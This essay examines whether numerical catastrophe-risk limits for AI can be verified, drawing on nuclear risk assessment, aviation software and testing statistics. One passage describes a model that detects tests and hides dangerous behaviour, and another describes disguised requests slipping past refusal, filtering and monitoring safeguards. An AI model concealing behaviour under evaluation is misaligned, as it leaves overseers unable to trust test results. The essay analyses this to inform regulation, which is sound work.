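A limit on AI is useful only if a regulator can tell whether a developer has met it. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at a 1 in a million yearly chance of catastrophe, and nobody can show that any advanced AI system meets it. Requiring proof would then ban these systems, while accepting weaker evidence as proof would make the limit a formality. If the regulator only asks developers to get as close as they can, the limit becomes an aim, as the large release goal was for American reactors. Someone who expects great benefits from AI could support the aim and oppose the ban, so two people can agree on the number and still disagree about whether companies should be allowed to release their models.

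Aircraft software shows how a risk limit can become a formality. Some equipment in airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said, roughly, that because nobody can prove the software's failure rate is that low, certifiers accept another method that doesn't prove it either. They add that some people called this a caricature. The method is a demanding set of working practices, which may serve passengers well but doesn't show that the software meets the limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no airliner crash has been blamed on a failure of software developed this way. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

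### How nuclear analysts reach tiny probabilities

Nuclear analysts calculate how likely an accident is instead of waiting for enough accidents to count. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the method. Analysts begin with an event that could lead to damage, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often it happens. They use an event tree to trace what follows as each safety system works or fails, and a fault tree to find which combinations of part failures would disable each system. They then multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for all paths that end in the same outcome.

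Here is one path, with invented figures:

- The plant loses its outside electricity supply: once in 20 years
- The first backup generator fails to start: 1 in 100
- The second one also fails: 1 in 100
- Operators don't restore cooling in time: 1 in 10
- The containment building leaks: 1 in 10

Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of 1 in 20 million, although none of them is below 1 in 100. Engineers can check a failure rate of 1 in 100 by starting generators a few hundred times, so they don't need to watch a reactor for 20 million years.

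The multiplication works only if the two generators fail independently. Suppose that 1 time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a flood, disables both. The yearly chance of a release would then rise to about 1 in 1.8 million, 11 times higher. Something like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where an earthquake cut off outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Analysts therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes of failure.

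They also need to know the plant's parts, have data on how often those parts fail, and be able to list the ways an accident could unfold. Even for reactors, the NRC says no practical method can guarantee that the list includes every important accident. The first big study of this kind, published in 1975, surprised many engineers by concluding that a small pipe break could matter more than the large one designers had planned for. Estimates of core damage are the most certain, estimates of how much radioactive material escapes are less certain, and estimates of deaths, which depend on things like the wind, are the least certain.

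Accidents are too rare for anyone to check the results against statistics. The NRC trusts the results because they rest on tested components and because reviewers and inspectors keep finding and correcting mistakes in them. It still doesn't base decisions on them alone.

### What AI lacks

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to adopt these methods but acknowledge the obstacles. An AI model has no part like a backup generator that engineers can take out and test to measure how often it fails. Its abilities come from billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit data.

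Data on failures is scarce too, and data from one model may not apply to the next. The NRC objects to estimating a reactor's risk from the world's accident record, because that treats all reactors as if they had the same design and operators. Pooling failure data across AI models is even harder to defend, since a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

The ways an accident could happen are also much harder to list. People use the same model for tax returns, chemistry and hacking, and its developer can't foresee every use. Attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them, and the model itself may find a way around a rule. Touzet and colleagues add that nobody can stage a real loss of control to see how often it happens.

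A developer could still try to combine safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a model trained to refuse dangerous requests answers 1 in 100 of them, a filter on its answers misses 1 in 100, and a system that watches for suspicious users misses 1 in 100. If the three are independent, 1 dangerous request in a million gets through. But suppose 1 request in 1,000 is disguised so well that each safeguard has only an even chance of catching it. Each safeguard could still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100, yet about 1 request in 8,000 would get past all three. Even with every failure rate measured correctly, the developer would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 125 by assuming independence.

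Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail independently so that one could catch another's mistakes. In experiments, the extra programs helped, but much less than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and argue that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees. A reactor's designers must show that the core would survive a major pipe break even if the worst single safety-system failure happened at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Both requirements apply however unlikely the failures are. The US Navy's submarine safety programme keeps probabilities out of certification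 altogether, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. Its inspectors instead want measurements and test records showing that the hull will stay watertight.

The claim is weaker for some of the five fields. In cybersecurity, the main example is a system that scores the severity of software flaws but provides no guarantees. A bank that passes a stress test has shown only that it could survive the hypothetical recession its regulator chose.

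Touzet and colleagues think some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and they want research into AI that developers could prove safe. Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't make the probability zero, because it applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Similarly, a reactor that can survive every accident its designers considered can still have one they missed.

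### What testing can show

A developer that can't calculate the risk could try to measure it by running the system many times. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 4.7 million trials.

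Three million trials would not be enough for a chatbot, although it answers far more questions than that every day, because the nuclear figure is a limit per year and a chatbot's failures add up over all the uses in a year. Suppose a developer runs a billion tests without a failure. It can rule out a rate above 3 in a billion per test, but if people use the model a billion times a year, that rate would still allow three failures a year. To bring the bound down to 1 in a million a year, the developer would need 3 million billion failure-free tests, the equivalent of 3 million years of normal use.

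Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and other critical software. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program who has watched it run for some time without failing. She should expect an even chance that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, she would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

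Finding and fixing faults improves a program less and less, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In tests of one military system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In another set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

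An observer can reach high confidence after a short test if she was already confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000. She essentially has to believe from the start that it will last the million hours. A developer's good record can't justify much of that confidence. If a company's methods have produced 20 safe models in a row, and we knew nothing about those methods beforehand, the standard estimate of the chance that the next model is unsafe is 1 in 22.

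Unlike the aircraft makers of 1993, AI developers can run a million copies of a model at once and collect a billion hours of testing in six weeks. This would miss any failure that takes a year to develop, and the tests might not resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests practical, and that the main doubts had shifted to whether testers could trust the test set-up and the check on whether each answer was right.

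Small differences between tests and real use can matter a lot for language models. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after trivial formatting changes.

The 3/n bound fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the bound assumes that a dangerous system is as likely to fail in each trial as it would be in use. A model that hides its dangerous behaviour whenever it detects a test will pass 3 million trials as easily as a safe model would. A developer who put the chance of such concealment at 1 in 100 before the trials should therefore still put it at about 1 in 100 afterwards. To meet a limit of 1 in a million, the developer would need extraordinarily strong evidence of some other kind that the model isn't doing this, perhaps from examining its internal workings. Imperfect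 concealment is less of a problem, since a model that failed to recognise one test in 1,000 would probably reveal its dangerous behaviour during the trials.

Levy and Perl are more hopeful about testing. In their proposal, a regulator chooses an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. Testers then estimate the system's failure rate without looking inside it. They don't need millions of trials, because they measure how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. If these measurements follow a bell curve, the testers can estimate the chance of a failure from the curve's tail.

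This is a reasonable way to test an automatic braking system, the example Levy and Perl work through. But whether a system meets a limit of 1 in a million depends on the far end of the curve, where there may be no measurements. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't always fit. Their method also excludes deliberate attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon.

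### What developers and lawmakers do now

AI developers mostly avoid the problem by using capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that these thresholds mainly show whether a harm is possible. A test may show that a model could help someone write malware, but not how many criminals would use it or how well their targets would be defended.

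In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Meta scored 22% for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Nearly every developer scored zero for justifying departures from other industries' norms, the duty Campos and colleagues proposed.

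Some of the policies put numbers on how bad an outcome would have to be to count as severe or catastrophic. xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither sets a limit on how likely such an outcome may be. An FN curve needs both the number of deaths (N) and their frequency (F), and the British nuclear regulator gives both for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

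The low scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than behaviour, and developers revise these documents. The criteria also come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the grading study, so a developer with a different approach to safety would lose marks. But the documents state no probability, whichever criteria are used to grade them.

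Some developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Anthropic's policy, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could then gradually rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the 25th could be about 11 times as risky as the original model.

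European rules require developers to decide how much risk they will accept, but don't set the level for them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the level themselves but must fix it in advance, in measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers must leave a safety margin, for example in case a test has missed some of what a model can do. But the code lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate", so they can comply without stating a probability.

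California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. The law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and a vague policy is harder to violate. Levy and Perl found no numerical limit on acceptable risk in any major framework, including those of the EU, China and the United States.

Researchers have begun to produce the estimates needed for such a number. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that other researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each would succeed without AI, and uses a model's test scores to judge how much AI would help. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they happen constantly, so there is a record to check estimates against, although victims often keep attacks secret. There is no such record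 for extinction. The widely quoted estimates of 10% or more are personal judgements that nobody has built up from measured steps, as is done for a reactor.

### Refusing permission, or using the limit as a guide

Russell thinks developers who don't know how to meet a numerical requirement should still have to meet it, so a developer's failure to show that a system is safe is a reason not to release it. Otherwise the least understood technology would face the weakest rules, and a company could avoid regulation by not studying its own product.

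This is persuasive as a rule about who has to provide the evidence, but harder to defend as a demand for proof of 1 in a million, which American nuclear operators don't have to give either. To show from their operating record alone that large releases happen less than once in a million reactor-years, the world's 400 or so reactors would have to run for about 7,500 years without a large release.

Russell's rule would not necessarily stop all AI, because a developer can sometimes show that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. A model that can't plan a simple chemical synthesis won't design a nerve agent, however people phrase their requests. Showing this kind of inability is the closest AI comes to the firm guarantees in other industries, but it stops working once models can do the harm or hide that they can. A strict limit would then ban those models, which is probably what Russell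 wants until someone can make them safe.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions for now but not settle them, mainly because AI risk estimates are so unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. They suggest that a company choose a risk limit, work out roughly which abilities would push the risk above it, and set its capability thresholds there. The company would base day-to-day decisions mainly on those thresholds. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

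This is close to how the NRC uses its own estimates, alongside engineering rules and inspections. The danger is that an AI company can set aside an unwelcome estimate far more freely than a reactor operator can. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a high estimate, because the capability is very useful or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. A company under commercial pressure will often find such a reason.

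It may also be tempted to produce low estimates. They suggest asking different experts about different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the total. This makes it harder to arrange a low total, but the experts may still all be too optimistic. If five experts each put their step at a third of its true probability, multiplying their estimates will give a total that is 243 times too low.

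A rough estimate is more useful for showing that a system breaks a limit than for showing that it meets one. If the estimated risk is 1 in 100 a year and could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the true risk is still at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times a limit of 1 in a million. But an estimate of 1 in 10 million with the same possible error doesn't show that a system meets the limit, since the true risk could be 1 in 10,000. A regulator could therefore use the limit to decide the clear failures now and treat it as one consideration among several in the remaining cases.

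Littlewood and Strigini also suggest openly setting a less strict requirement, at least for the first years of use, when nobody can show that a system is safe enough. How much risk people will accept would then be a political decision, and engineers would not have to stretch their evidence. If the best available evidence supports only 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to write that figure into the rules and defend it in public, instead of writing 1 in a million and accepting evidence for 1 in 10,000.
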